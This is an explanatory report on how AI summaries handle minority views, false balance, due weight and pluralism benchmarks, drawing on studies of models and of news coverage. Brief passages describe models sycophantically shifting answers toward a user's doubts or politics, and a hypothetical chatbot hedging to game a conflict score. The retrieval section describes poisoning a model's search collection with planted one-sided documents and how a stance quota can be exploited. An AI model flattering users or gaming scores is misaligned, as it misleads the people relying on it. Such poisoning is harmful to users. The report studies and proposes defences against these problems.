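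People who feel outnumbered may also write more cautiously, and a model might treat a hesitant comment as less important. The evidence for this is indirect. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that summarising Japanese YouTube videos about health removed many conversational expressions of doubt, such as "I sort of think", which made formal ones relatively more prominent. Removing hesitation could make a tentative view sound firmer than its holder intended, but this finding doesn't show that summarisers drop tentative views more often than confident ones.

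Political lean doesn't fit the evidence well as a general explanation. The left-of-centre advantage in the European Parliament is about the direction of a speaker's politics, not how many people share them. In earlier benchmarks, models gave more room to left-leaning tweets but less to left-leaning news. *When Bigger Isn't Better* found that models underrepresented centrist articles.

Models may simply tend to make general points. Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, asked models how a proposed US regulation should change and compared their answers with the comments people had sent the agency. Only 18% to 30% of the models' points matched a real comment. The models made broad criticisms but offered few of the citations, technical details and personal experiences that people had supplied. Most models matched the claims of government commenters most often (up to 68%) and those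 of labour unions least often (as low as 26%). Telling a model to answer as a particular kind of person didn't remove the skew.

The models in this test wrote their own comments, so the test doesn't measure what they leave out when summarising other people's. But if a model also favours general points when summarising, it would tend to leave out a comment about which entrance a wheelchair user needs, even if it had no bias against disabled people or small groups. This might explain why statistically unusual opinions are poorly represented. It would explain less about how summaries treat people who merely feel outnumbered, since most of what they write is ordinary.

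### Models released in 2026

The models tested in DeliberationBank and the European Parliament study all date from 2025 or earlier, and there seems to be no comparable measurement of omission for models released in 2026. GPT-5's weaker order bias suggests that order bias may decrease as models improve, but this is evidence from only one model.

The closest evidence on newer models is about how they sort comments, which is often done before summarising. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,260 public comments on a US rule about which foods shops must stock to accept food assistance benefits. Two of the models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were released in 2026. Each model classified every comment as supporting or opposing the rule and named the comment's main argument in one or two words.

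All four models correctly identified which side a comment took in 93% to 96% of the comments that people had also labelled, but they sorted the arguments into very different themes. GPT-5.4 found an average of 237 themes, Gemini 3.1 Pro 232, Llama 3.3 70B 162 and Mistral Medium 137. The overlap between two models' lists of themes averaged 0.03, where 1 would mean identical lists. This measure exaggerates the disagreement because it counts "cost" and "expense" as different themes. However, even a single model's lists overlapped by only 0.13 when the researchers reworded the instructions.

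Sorting opinions into fewer themes can hide the views of small minorities. A model might combine disabled access with bus journeys under "transport", and whoever writes the summary from those themes may never learn that six residents raised disabled access. The model's accuracy at identifying which side each resident is on can be high even when this happens, because all six would still be correctly counted as opponents.

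Giving the models a fixed list of 17 categories made them agree more, but Najera and colleagues argue that this hid their disagreements without resolving them. Using several models doesn't guarantee that every viewpoint will appear. In a smaller test, a person labelled 40 comments, saw the four models' labels and could then revise her own. Her revisions often introduced an interpretation that none of the models had suggested.

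## False balance, or when equal treatment misleads

A summary can also give a view more room than it deserves. In 2018, BBC Radio Cambridgeshire invited Rupert Read, a Green Party campaigner, to debate Philip Foster, who denied climate change, about whether it is real. Read refused because he considered the science settled, and a science broadcaster took his place. *The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance* (Terzian, 2025) uses the episode as an example of false balance, or presenting positions as equally well supported when the evidence strongly favours one. Terzian reports that 97% of scientists at the time accepted that climate change was real.

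False balance occurs only when a summary hides that the evidence clearly favours one answer to a factual question. A summary can fairly include a minority opinion, because a view can be rare without being wrong. Only two residents worry that ambulances will arrive late, for example, but nobody has shown that they are mistaken, so the summary can give them a sentence. It can also give equal room to residents who want a quieter street and residents who want a more convenient one, since no evidence could prove either preference wrong.

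A summary can accurately report how many people hold a view and still create false balance. Suppose half of the residents' comments said that exhaust fumes are harmless. A summary that divided space in proportion to the comments would give that claim half the space. This would accurately reflect what residents wrote, but a reader might conclude that doctors are evenly divided on whether the fumes are harmful.

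### The argument against equal room

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- Readers take equal room as a sign of equal support.
- On some factual questions, one answer has much more support than the other.
- Equal room on those questions therefore misinforms readers.

Terzian explains why even a careful reader might accept the inference. If two art historians disagree about whether an unsigned painting is by a famous artist, and the owner has no reason to trust one over the other, it is sensible for the owner to suspend judgement. Someone who hears two experts disagree on the radio is in the same position, except that the producer may know that nearly every other expert agrees with one of them. Terzian therefore blames the news organisation, not the audience, for the mistaken conclusion.

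Even within one subject, opposing views have unequal support on some questions but not others. The University of Chicago regularly asks a panel of leading economists whether they agree with statements about policy. *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016) used four of these statements in an experiment.

| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
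|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Automation is a central reason why US wages have stagnated | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| A higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% |

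Giving both sides equal space would misrepresent the panel's views on carbon taxes and taxi fares, but not on the minimum wage. The argument also depends on readers having nothing else to correct their impression. A pair of quotations shouldn't mislead someone who sees these percentages.

### Climate change in four newspapers

In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) measured how often newspapers gave the two sides equal space on global warming. They found 3,543 news stories from 1988 to 2002 in four leading American papers, including the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. They analysed a sample of 636, of which 340 dealt with whether human activity was contributing to the warming.

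| Treatment of the human contribution | Share of the 340 articles |
|---|---|
| Presents only the case that it exists | 5.9% |
| Presents both sides but emphasises that it exists | 35.3% |
| Gives both sides roughly equal attention | 52.7% |
| Presents both sides but emphasises doubt | 6.2% |

In 1988 and 1989, most articles emphasised the human contribution. Equal attention became common from 1990, which Boykoff and Boykoff attribute to growing political conflict over the issue and to a small group of well-publicised sceptics.

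They compared the articles with the findings of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. But they write that the IPCC became more confident over these years. An article that gave both sides equal attention was therefore probably less misleading in 1990 than in 2002, although articles from both years count equally toward the total of 52.7%.

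The study examined what newspapers printed and did not measure what readers believed. An early post on the blog Inkstain objects that, according to the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., surveys had repeatedly found that the American public already accepted the scientific consensus. If so, the coverage did less damage than its critics suppose. But people can accept that the climate is warming and still underestimate how much scientists agree about it, so an experiment is needed to find out how balanced coverage affects readers.

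### What readers infer from two opposing experts

Koehler showed 402 people online one of the four economic statements, with the percentages of economists on the panel who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. Some also read two comments, which they knew he had chosen so that one came from an economist who agreed and the other from one who disagreed. Everyone then rated how much the panel agreed, estimated the chance that two random members would share an opinion, and predicted how many of 20 more economists would agree with the statement.

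The comments made people perceive less agreement on carbon taxes and taxi fares, and made little difference on the other two statements. They also made people less likely to think that economists agreed enough about carbon taxes or taxi fares to guide government policy. Both effects were small. The effect on perceived agreement accounted for about 3% of the variation in people's answers that other factors in the analysis didn't explain. It was clearer in people's general sense of agreement than in their predictions about 20 more economists, which showed no statistically reliable effect on their own.

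Koehler also ran three experiments with film reviews. People saw how many critics had given each of ten unnamed films a positive, mixed or negative review, and estimated each film's overall score out of 100. Those who also read extracts from the most positive and most negative reviews scored the acclaimed films 2 to 5 points lower. The difference was largest when people had to rate each extract first, which forced them to pay attention to it.

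In that third experiment, people who read the extracts also thought that critics disagreed much more. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had just read the two most extreme reviews of every film. When asked whether "the reviews" often disagreed, they may reasonably have thought of those.

One possible explanation is that people struggle to discount an example even when they know how it was chosen. Koehler describes a 1980 experiment in which people saw an interview with a sadistic prison guard and generalised to other guards, although they knew the researchers had picked him for his unusual cruelty. Another possible explanation is that people who see two sides start from an even split and adjust too little. The experiments can't separate these explanations.

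Earlier studies, which gave readers no count of experts, had mixed results. Koehler cites several in which newspaper articles made readers think experts were more divided by including the discredited claim that vaccines are linked to autism. But in a 2004 study, adding a comment from a dissenting expert had no reliable effect. In a 2012 study, opposing articles made readers less certain about one scientific issue and more certain about another.

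Readers do seem to draw conclusions about expert agreement from quotations, but it is less clear that giving both sides equal room is the cause. Koehler compared two opposing comments with none, but not with a nine-to-one split. *When fairness is flawed* (Imundo and Rapp, 2021) reports three experiments on climate change. A contrarian view lowered people's estimates of scientific agreement whether it appeared alone or alongside the consensus view, and whether or not the contrarian was an expert. If merely hearing the contrarian view lowers these estimates, cutting it from half an article to a tenth might not help much.

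### Saying where the evidence lies

Another remedy is to keep both views and say how much support each has, which journalism researchers call weight-of-evidence reporting. In Imundo and Rapp's experiments, people who read a statement about the scientific consensus after the contrarian argument no longer underestimated scientific agreement, and some measures of their beliefs rose. Northwestern University's *False balance in news coverage of climate change* (2022) quotes Rapp explaining that people readily use the consensus view when reminded of it. He also warns that people tend to believe claims they can easily recall, so a false claim may seem more credible when they encounter it again.

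This can be true even though Koehler found that quotations distort the impressions of people who also have exact percentages. His comparison group saw the percentages without any quotations, so his result shows that the quotations weakened the effect of the numbers, not that the numbers were useless. A reader who gets both may still be better informed than one who gets only the quotations.

Wording and presentation probably matter too. Koehler cites research in which describing an expert as one of the few who disagreed didn't fully undo the effect of false balance. In another study, figures on scientific agreement about vaccines countered false balance better when they appeared with a photograph of scientists who held the majority view. This suggests giving a number in a written summary, where one exists, and putting it next to the dissenting view. The order may matter less, since Koehler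 found that people perceived the same level of agreement whether the percentages came before or after the comments.

### Due weight and due impartiality

Some institutions have written rules against giving all views equal space by default. Wikipedia's neutrality policy requires editors to represent every significant view that reliable sources have published, in proportion to its prominence in those sources. Editors call this due weight. Under the policy, a view's popularity among editors or the general public doesn't count. A view held by only a tiny minority may have its own article but gets no space in a general one. The policy's example is the article on the Earth, which doesn't discuss modern belief in a flat Earth.

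Due weight is a form of proportional share based on support in reliable sources rather than the number of people who hold a view. An encyclopedia article on street closures would rely on published traffic studies and give no weight to the opinions of the 40 residents who expect a safer street. The council's summary can't follow this rule throughout because it is meant to report what residents wrote, but it can follow the rule in its own factual claims.

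British broadcasters must show due impartiality. The BBC's editorial guidelines, which Terzian quotes, call for "due weight to events, opinion and main strands of argument". Ofcom, the regulator, defines "due" in its Broadcasting Code as adequate or appropriate to the subject and nature of the programme, so broadcasters don't have to divide time equally or include every argument. In 2014 the BBC Trust, then its governing body, added that programmes should try to establish where the weight of scientific agreement lies and make this clear to audiences.

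In 2022 the BBC's director of editorial policy, David Jordan, said that everyone should expect the BBC to represent their views appropriately, even people who believe that the Earth is flat. Terzian treats this as an extreme case of false balance. Whether it is one depends on what "appropriately" means, since a programme about why some people believe in a flat Earth could represent them accurately without suggesting that they might be right.

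### If injuries rose during a trial

Suppose the council closes the street for a three-month trial and records nine injuries, compared with four in the previous three months. The summary should still report that 40 residents expect a safer street, but it shouldn't state as fact that the street will be safer. It should also put the injury figures beside the 40 comments, because a councillor who is about to vote needs to see them together.

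The summary shouldn't state that the closure is dangerous either. If the closure made no difference, and each of the 13 injuries was equally likely in either period, nine or more would fall in the trial about 13% of the time. The trial might also have taken place in winter, which could explain some of the difference. Saying that "the evidence contradicts these residents" would exaggerate how much the council knows. If injuries had risen from 40 to 90, chance would be a very poor explanation, but the council would still have to rule out other causes, such as nearby roadworks.

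A summary can therefore mislead by overstating the strength of evidence as well as by understating it. Reporting the two injury counts is safer than calling them proof or leaving them out.

### Who decides what is settled

The most serious objection to due weight is that someone has to decide which questions are settled, and that person may be biased. Audiences also disagree about who is neutral. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) cites a 2018 survey in which 22% of respondents thought the BBC leaned left and 18% thought it leaned right. Among left-wing respondents, 41% saw a right-wing bias and 9% a left-wing one. Among right-wing respondents, 50% saw a left-wing bias and 14% a right-wing one. When an editor judges that a question is settled, many people are likely to see the decision as political, and some of them may be right.

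Experts can also agree and be wrong. For decades most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid. In the 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren argued that a bacterium caused most of them, and they won a Nobel Prize for this in 2005. A strict due-weight rule would have given their idea very little room when doctors most needed to hear about it.

The rule can even keep an error from being corrected. If editors and journals treat dissenters as unreliable because they dissent, anyone who later counts the reliable sources will find almost no dissent, which will seem to confirm that the question was settled. A government or company that wants to silence a critic can also accuse anyone who quotes that critic of false balance. Giving each side equal space is crude, but it leaves the person in charge less power to decide whose views are heard.

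Part of the reply is that giving each side equal room doesn't remove this power. A producer who invites two people has already decided that there are two sides and chosen who speaks for each. Believers in a flat Earth don't get half of every programme about geography because someone has judged their claim too weak.

Reporting the weight of evidence also doesn't require leaving dissenters out. In Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting*, Imundo and Rapp say that a strong statement of the evidence can still allow "for fringe voices to be heard". In the 1980s, a journalist could have written that most doctors blamed ulcers on stress and acid but that two researchers had evidence for a bacterium. That would have been true when published and would still be true today, unlike the claim that stress causes ulcers.

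These replies work much better for a rule that labels views than for one that omits them. Wikipedia's rule does both, so the objection about ulcers applies to it more strongly than to the BBC Trust's advice. Even with these replies, it is still hard to choose whose agreement to count. Koehler's percentages come from economists at elite American universities, and another panel might have divided differently. A summary can at least say who was on the panel, so that readers can judge.

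### Questions that mix fact and value

Accusations of false balance are easiest to abuse when a question combines facts with values. Boykoff and Boykoff also examined 367 articles about what governments should do about global warming. They found that 78.2% gave roughly equal attention to a range of responses, from cautious and voluntary to urgent and mandatory. They counted this as bias too, because they held that scientists agreed on the need for immediate, mandatory action.

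Inkstain's *Boykoff revisited* (2008) accepts that the study found a real problem in how journalists described the science, but objects that it confuses scientific findings with judgments about what people ought to do. The objection is strong. Climate scientists can estimate how much warming a given level of emissions would cause, but whether to impose costs on today's drivers for the sake of people in 2100 also depends on what a society owes to future generations. Boykoff and Boykoff cite a declaration by scientists as evidence of scientific agreement on mandatory action, but they also cite a treaty that governments signed.

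They quote the writer Ross Gelbspan but don't follow the distinction he makes. He argues that giving both sides equal weight is a basic check on bias in political and social questions, but causes trouble when journalists apply it to scientific ones.

Separating questions of fact from questions of value usually helps. Whether to close the street depends on how the closure would affect injuries, deliveries and bus times, and on how much each of these matters. A summary can present the evidence on injuries according to its strength and still fully describe the view of a shopkeeper who thinks a small gain in safety isn't worth losing her business. Strong safety evidence wouldn't make her priorities factually wrong.

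A dispute between politicians doesn't make a factual claim a matter of values. Terzian describes research on the BBC's coverage of the 2019 UK election, when the Conservatives claimed to be building 40 new hospitals. Television bulletins paired the claim with a rebuttal from the Labour leader, while BBC fact-checkers reported online that the claim was wrong. Viewers who saw only the bulletins got two politicians' opinions about a claim the BBC had already checked.

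Some words make it hard to separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. One economist who rejected the statement about taxi fares wrote that efficiency isn't the same as welfare, and added that higher fares at busy times were probably a good policy. This economist may have agreed with the majority about what would happen but disagreed about whether to call it a benefit when some people would lose. Counting that answer as factual dissent makes the experts seem more divided about the facts than they are. "Safe" can cause the same problem, because two people can accept the same injury figures and disagree about how much risk is tolerable.

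### Models and doubtful users

Language models could produce false balance for a different reason. Training can make them sycophantic, meaning that they give users the answers those users seem to want. If a user doubts that vaccines are safe, a sycophantic model might describe vaccine safety as an open debate.

In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (July 2026), Cheon found no such drift in three small open models (versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral with 7 or 8 billion parameters). Cheon collected 135,000 answers to questions about climate change, vaccines and evolution, and varied whether the user sounded neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical. He measured how often the answers used phrases that assert the consensus, hedge or present two sides as equal.

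On climate change, phrases suggesting false balance were no more common in Llama's answers when the user was more sceptical. Assertions of the consensus were almost three times as common in Llama's answers to a strong sceptic as in its answers to a neutral user. They were somewhat more common in Qwen's answers to the sceptic, and their frequency hardly changed in Mistral's. Counting phrases is a crude measure, so Cheon also used another model to compare pairs of Llama's answers. That model rated the answer to the sceptic as more assertive in 63.6% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference.

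The models were less steady in other conditions. Llama corrected myths about vaccines slightly less firmly when the user was sceptical. In conversations about climate change where a user pressed the point for five turns, Llama's overall score for assertiveness barely moved, from 2.63 to 2.54, but its statements of basic facts weakened by 0.38 and its corrections of myths strengthened by 0.50. Qwen's overall score fell by 0.22. Cheon tested few questions in these longer conversations, so the sizes of these changes are uncertain.

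Cheon also used a simple classifier to detect from the models' internal activity whether the user was sceptical. It was right every time with Llama and Qwen, but only 72% of the time with Mistral. He concludes that Mistral's answers stayed the same in short exchanges because its internal activity barely reflected the user's doubt. Its answers did change over five turns, so a model can pass a short test of this kind and still change its answers in a longer conversation. These models are much smaller and older than the leading models of late 2026, and the result doesn't show how those would behave.

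### Measuring how answers handle conflicting sources

False balance can also come from the documents a model reads. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, June 2026) measures whether an answer acknowledges disagreement among its sources. A language model splits the answer into claims and, for each claim, labels every document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. This produces two scores, and lower is better on both. The first is the fraction of claims with at least one supporting and one contradicting document. The second is the share of contradicting documents among those that support or contradict a claim, averaged over all claims.

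A document that supports only part of a claim still counts as supporting it, so a sentence that mentions both sides can avoid a penalty. Suppose nine traffic studies found that closing streets reduces injuries and one found that it increases them. The table shows how four sentences would score if the model makes no mistakes and treats each sentence as one claim.

| Sentence | Supporting | Contradicting | Second score |
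|---|---|---|---|
| Closures reduce injuries. | 9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Closures increase injuries. | 1 | 9 | 0.9 |
| Closures usually reduce injuries but sometimes increase them. | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Closures may reduce injuries or increase them. | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The last sentence is false balance because it hides a nine-to-one split. It still scores as well as the accurate sentence above it, and better than the first, because the measure detects overconfidence but not underconfidence.

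It also ignores how reliable the documents are, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. One of their test sets contains planted passages that credit Barack Obama's memoir *Dreams from My Father* to other people, such as Joe Biden. The right label is "conflict", because the passages do conflict. But if a chatbot hedged about who wrote the book to improve its score, it would mislead its user.

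Liu and colleagues used the measure on reports that three models wrote from conflicting web pages about 100 disputed questions. With a plain prompt, between 51% and 54% of the claims had documents on both sides. Telling the models to hedge and acknowledge disagreement lowered this share by less than two percentage points, and more detailed instructions raised it for one model, Qwen3, from 54% to 56%. The researchers suggest that the detailed instructions led models to write separate claims such as "A reports X" and "B reports Y". Each of these can count as one-sided even though the pair attributes both views correctly, so a good summary of opinions might score badly.

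The measure was more useful for warning models about conflicting evidence. Four models used web pages to answer questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, then answered again after being shown which of their claims had conflicting evidence. Their accuracy rose by between 1 and 4 percentage points. But one model, which had correctly answered that Singapore bans only the import and sale of chewing gum, changed its answer because several official-looking pages said that chewing it was illegal too. Asking one model to first judge how trustworthy the pages were raised its accuracy only from 85.03% to 85.19%.

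### When balancing the sources misleads

Someone can also tilt a model's answers by adding true but one-sided documents to the collection it searches. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, October 2026) tested this with 210 controversial questions on 42 topics, such as whether shops should sell birth control without a prescription. Another model labelled each answer +1 if it favoured the proposal, −1 if it opposed it and 0 if it was neutral, and the researchers averaged the labels.

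The researchers' remedy is a quota, applied by a small program that sorts the retrieved documents by stance and passes on two in favour, two against and one neutral. If the top 20 results don't contain enough of one kind, the program searches as far as the 50th. The researchers also add an instruction to weigh the strongest evidence on each side even-handedly. The table shows the average stance when planted documents made up about 19% of those arguing for or against a topic.

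| Method | Planted documents in favour | Planted documents against |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | +0.373 | −0.325 |
| Instruction only | +0.256 | −0.291 |
| Quota only | +0.153 | +0.038 |
| Both | +0.024 | +0.019 |

The quota accounted for most of the effect, and the full method also moved four other models' answers back in the intended direction. However, an average near zero can come from neutral answers or from equal numbers of one-sided answers in each direction.

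The quota also depends on correct labels. For a question about electronic voting, the program labelled two documents as against voting machines when they were in favour, because they harshly criticised online voting. The model received four documents in favour and none against, and the number of planted documents rose from three to four.

Yang and colleagues tested only questions that have no single accepted answer. Selecting equal numbers of documents from each viewpoint is a defensible default for such questions, but the same quota would create false balance on a factual question with lopsided evidence. Suppose someone asks whether vaccines cause autism, and of the 50 documents retrieved, 45 say no, three are neutral and two say yes. The quota would include both documents that say yes among the five selected, raising their share from 4% to 40%. Searching further down the results makes false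 balance more likely, because the program keeps looking for a missing side even if it is missing for a good reason.

The instruction might limit the damage because it calls for balance only "if the question is genuinely contested". A model with accurate knowledge of the science could still answer correctly, but it would have to contradict the documents it had just received, and the researchers didn't test this.

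Developers could apply the quota only to questions that depend on values, or to the part of a question that does. A summary about birth control would then report the medical evidence on safety by its weight and balance the arguments about whether teenagers should need a doctor's permission. Some program or person would have to sort the questions, and users would rarely see how. Applying the quota to every question limits what an attacker can gain by flooding the collection with documents on one side of a real controversy. But on a settled question, an attacker who plants just two documents that rank in the top 50 can get two of the five places.

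## Contested questions with no set of opinions to summarise

Someone who asks a chatbot whether towns should close streets to cars usually doesn't give it a set of opinions to summarise. The chatbot still has to choose which views to mention and how much space to give each, and it could base that choice on several things.

Public opinion is one possible basis for dividing an answer between viewpoints. If a national poll found 60% in favour of closures, the case for them could get 60% of the answer. But most questions have no poll, and a national figure may be wrong for a particular town. Matching the overall split in a population can also hide errors about the groups within it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives an example with two groups of equal size, where 80% of the first and 20% of the second prefer option A. A model that swaps these figures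 still correctly predicts that half of all the people prefer A.

Expert opinion suits the question of whether closures reduce injuries, but it suits the rest of the debate less well, because a traffic engineer has no special authority on whether fewer injuries are worth a shop's lost trade. The published literature, which Wikipedia uses to decide due weight, also has gaps. Researchers may have studied injuries many times but never how wheelchair users reach a particular entrance.

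The fourth candidate is the range of reasonable positions, which an answer can cover without anyone knowing how many people hold each one.

### The range of reasonable answers

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, call this standard Overton pluralism. The name comes from the Overton window, the political science term for the ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. They define an answer as correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people from different backgrounds would agree with it. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree". The window is the set of all reasonable answers, and a model meets the standard if its response includes them all.

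Under distributional pluralism, a model gives each answer as often as a population does. If 70% of a town supports a closure, the model would say yes to about 70 of every 100 people who asked and no to the other 30. This is useful for simulating a survey, but each person would hear only one view.

Wu and Bodhwani measure Overton pluralism with two fractions, both of which need a reference list of views that people actually hold or consider defensible:

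- Coverage is the number of views on the list that appear in the answer, divided by the number of views on the list.
- Validity is the number of views in the answer that match the list, divided by the number of views in the answer.

Suppose a survey of the town finds the same six viewpoints as the 100 comments. A chatbot names four: safety, cleaner air, shop deliveries, and a fear that closed streets attract gangs, which nobody in the survey shares. Its coverage is 3/6, or 0.50, and its validity is 3/4, or 0.75. If it listed 20 views that included all six, its coverage would rise to 1 but its validity would fall to 0.30. If it instead added "safer crossings" to its original four, repeating the safety point, and a scorer counted this as a separate match, its validity would rise to 4/5. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend removing paraphrases before scoring.

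Neither fraction depends on how many people hold a view or how much space that view gets. Summary B, which gives each viewpoint one sentence, scores 1 on both, and an answer with ten sentences on ambulances and one on everything else would too.

### Asking people whether an answer includes their view

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test in which the people who hold a view judge whether an answer represents it. The 1,208 participants matched the US population by age, gender, ethnicity and party, and each answered three of 60 questions. Fifteen questions were political, such as whether to tighten gun laws, and 45 covered subjects such as work, religion and family.

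For each question, participants wrote their opinion in up to 300 characters. They then rated how well answers from eight models represented it, from 1 to 5, and voted on at least ten opinions by other participants. A program sorted the participants into groups that had voted alike, and each group counts as one viewpoint. An answer covers a viewpoint if the group's average rating of it is at least 4, which means "mostly represented". A model's score is the fraction of viewpoints its answers cover, averaged over the questions. A second score weights each viewpoint by the number of people in its group.

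The program found six viewpoints on gun laws. About 61% of people wanted stricter laws to reduce violence, and about 5% wanted some regulation but also affirmed the right to bear arms. An answer that represented only these two viewpoints would score 2/6, or 0.33, on the first measure and 0.66 on the second.

Some of these groups have only about three people, which is 5% of the roughly 60 who answered each question, and their ratings alone determine whether an answer covers their viewpoint. Averaging the ratings can also be harsh. If five people give ratings of 5, 5, 5, 2 and 2, the average is 3.8 and the viewpoint counts as missing, even though three of them feel fully represented.

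| | Every viewpoint counts equally | Weighted by number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Covering only the largest group on each question | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Covering every viewpoint that at least one model covered | 0.69 | 0.77 |

On the weighted measure, representing only the largest group on each question would beat every model except DeepSeek V3. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings vary more in large groups, because people who share a viewpoint can disagree about whether an answer represents it. People may also have wanted more than a mention of their view. Someone whose view gets one clause among five others might give the answer a 3, in which case the test measures how much prominence an answer gives a view as well as whether it includes it.

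The models' ranking depended on the subject. OpenAI's o4-mini did best on the political questions but had the lowest weighted score on the others. DeepSeek V3 had the lowest unweighted score on the political questions and the highest weighted score on the others. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier.

Because human ratings are expensive, the researchers also had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict them for the political questions. They report a correlation of 0.88 between the resulting ranking of models and the human one. But they replaced only one model's ratings at a time, so seven of the eight scores in each comparison still came from people. Ranking all eight models by their predicted scores gives a correlation with the human ranking of only about 0.26. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came seventh in the human ranking, came first in the predicted one. A developer who used predicted scores to compare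 several new models could easily pick the wrong one.

### Why a wide range can look biased

Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their scores with those from Model Slant, an earlier study in which people judged pairs of answers for political slant. Seven models and 15 questions appeared in both. The correlation between range and perceived neutrality was −0.41, so models that covered more viewpoints tended to seem less neutral. For example, o4-mini had the widest range on these questions but was rated the second most slanted model in the earlier study.

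With only seven models, a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance more than a third of the time. The correlation is better evidence that range and neutrality are different than that one reduces the other. A comparison of two Llama models also suggests that they are different. Meta said that Llama 4 gave strongly slanted answers half as often as Llama 3.3, yet Llama 3.3 covered more viewpoints on both sets of questions.

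An answer can have one of these qualities without the other. The sentence "Towns must balance safety against convenience" favours neither side, but it would leave most of the 100 residents feeling unrepresented. Summary B represents all of them, but four of its six sentences oppose the closure, so a reader looking for slant would probably find some. When one side has more distinct reasons than the other, an answer that includes every reason will look lopsided.

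### Who draws the boundary

Sorensen and colleagues propose starting with a survey and then removing unreasonable answers. That could mean asking people which answers are reasonable, setting a minimum level of support, or leaving the decision to whoever runs the system.

A minimum level of support is less neutral than it sounds, because its effect depends on how finely opinions are divided. If a view needed 5% support to count, the street example would lose only the argument about ambulances. At 15%, only the arguments about safety and cleaner air would remain, so an answer with no argument against the closure would get full marks. A summary could do the same under justified representation.

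Poole-Dayan and colleagues do not require a view to be reasonable. They count any group that the program finds among their American participants, so the same questions would produce a different window in another country.

Developers also draw a boundary when they train a model to refuse certain requests. *POW* (2025) tested which political positions models would argue for. Most would not or could not argue for authoritarian positions of the left or right, or for positions that combined free-market economics with social liberalism. Meta's Llama models would argue for a wider range of positions in version 4 than in version 2, so the boundary can move with a new release.

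Popular but false views are harder to handle. Suppose 25% of the town believes that exhaust fumes are harmless. Under Sorensen and colleagues' definition, this level of support could make the claim reasonable even if the evidence contradicts it, and omitting it would then reduce an answer's coverage. They acknowledge that a badly drawn window of reasonable answers could produce false balance, and suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has. A stricter definition would exclude refuted claims, but someone would have to decide which claims count as refuted.

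The benchmark mostly avoids this problem by using questions that facts alone can't settle, but opinions about policy often contain factual claims. For example, the largest group on gun control wants stricter laws "to reduce violence", and research could show that a particular law wouldn't reduce it.

The range of views people see can also depend on what they tell the model. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that answers covered fewer views once a user had revealed a belief. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 450 policy dilemmas, adding either a user's opinion or a description of the user's political type. Some models shifted their position more in response to the opinion, and others more in response to the description. A score based on neutral questions may therefore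 overstate the range of views shown to a user who has revealed their politics.

### Comparing models' suggestions with public comments

A reference list can also come from what people have written about a detailed proposal. Spangher and colleagues used public comments this way to test comments written by models. Their collection, DOCKET, holds 42.3 million comments on US federal regulations from 2016 to 2026, and the test used 558 sets of proposals and comments. Other models split the public comments and the model-written ones into separate claims and looked for matches between the two.

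Validity, the share of the models' claims that matched a real comment, was 18% to 30%. Coverage, the share of people's claims that a model also made, was 27% to 40% with plain instructions. Combining the answers GPT-5 gave in the roles of seven kinds of commenter, such as a company or a union, raised its coverage from 38% to 60%, mostly because the combined answers contained several times as many claims. Its validity hardly changed, rising from 18% to 20%.

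A claim that matches no comment may still be reasonable. More than half of the models' claims were on the same topic as a real comment but made a point no commenter had made, and some of those points may have been good.

When a model and a commenter addressed the same point, the model was more likely to agree if the commenter was from government and less likely to agree if the commenter was from a labour union. Spangher and colleagues found that other commenters also agreed less with unions than with any other group, but this tendency was stronger in the models. The researchers think this is partly because models favour the procedural and economic arguments that governments and companies use. Models also preferred amending a proposal to rejecting it. 5% of GPT-5 mini's claims opposed a proposal outright, compared with 30% of people's claims.

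Most tests of political bias compare Democrats with Republicans, so they may not detect a lean towards institutions.

### How two developers define even-handedness

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) defines bias as five faults in an answer:

- dismissing the user's political view, beyond disagreeing about facts;
- amplifying the political stance in the user's question;
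- presenting a political opinion as the model's own;
- emphasising one perspective where several legitimate ones exist, unless the user asked for one side;
- refusing to discuss a political question without a good reason.

The test has about 500 questions on 100 topics, each worded in five ways, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5 Thinking scores each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1. To develop the scoring, OpenAI wrote reference answers that follow its *Model Spec* (2025), a rulebook for how its models should behave, but even these answers score above 0.

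OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors, the worst of which scored 0.138. Emotionally charged questions produced the most bias, and charged liberal questions produced more than charged conservative ones. OpenAI estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but that total includes responses on non-political topics, such as recipes and spreadsheets. The grader was one of the models under test, so it may have given better scores to responses with habits that it shares.

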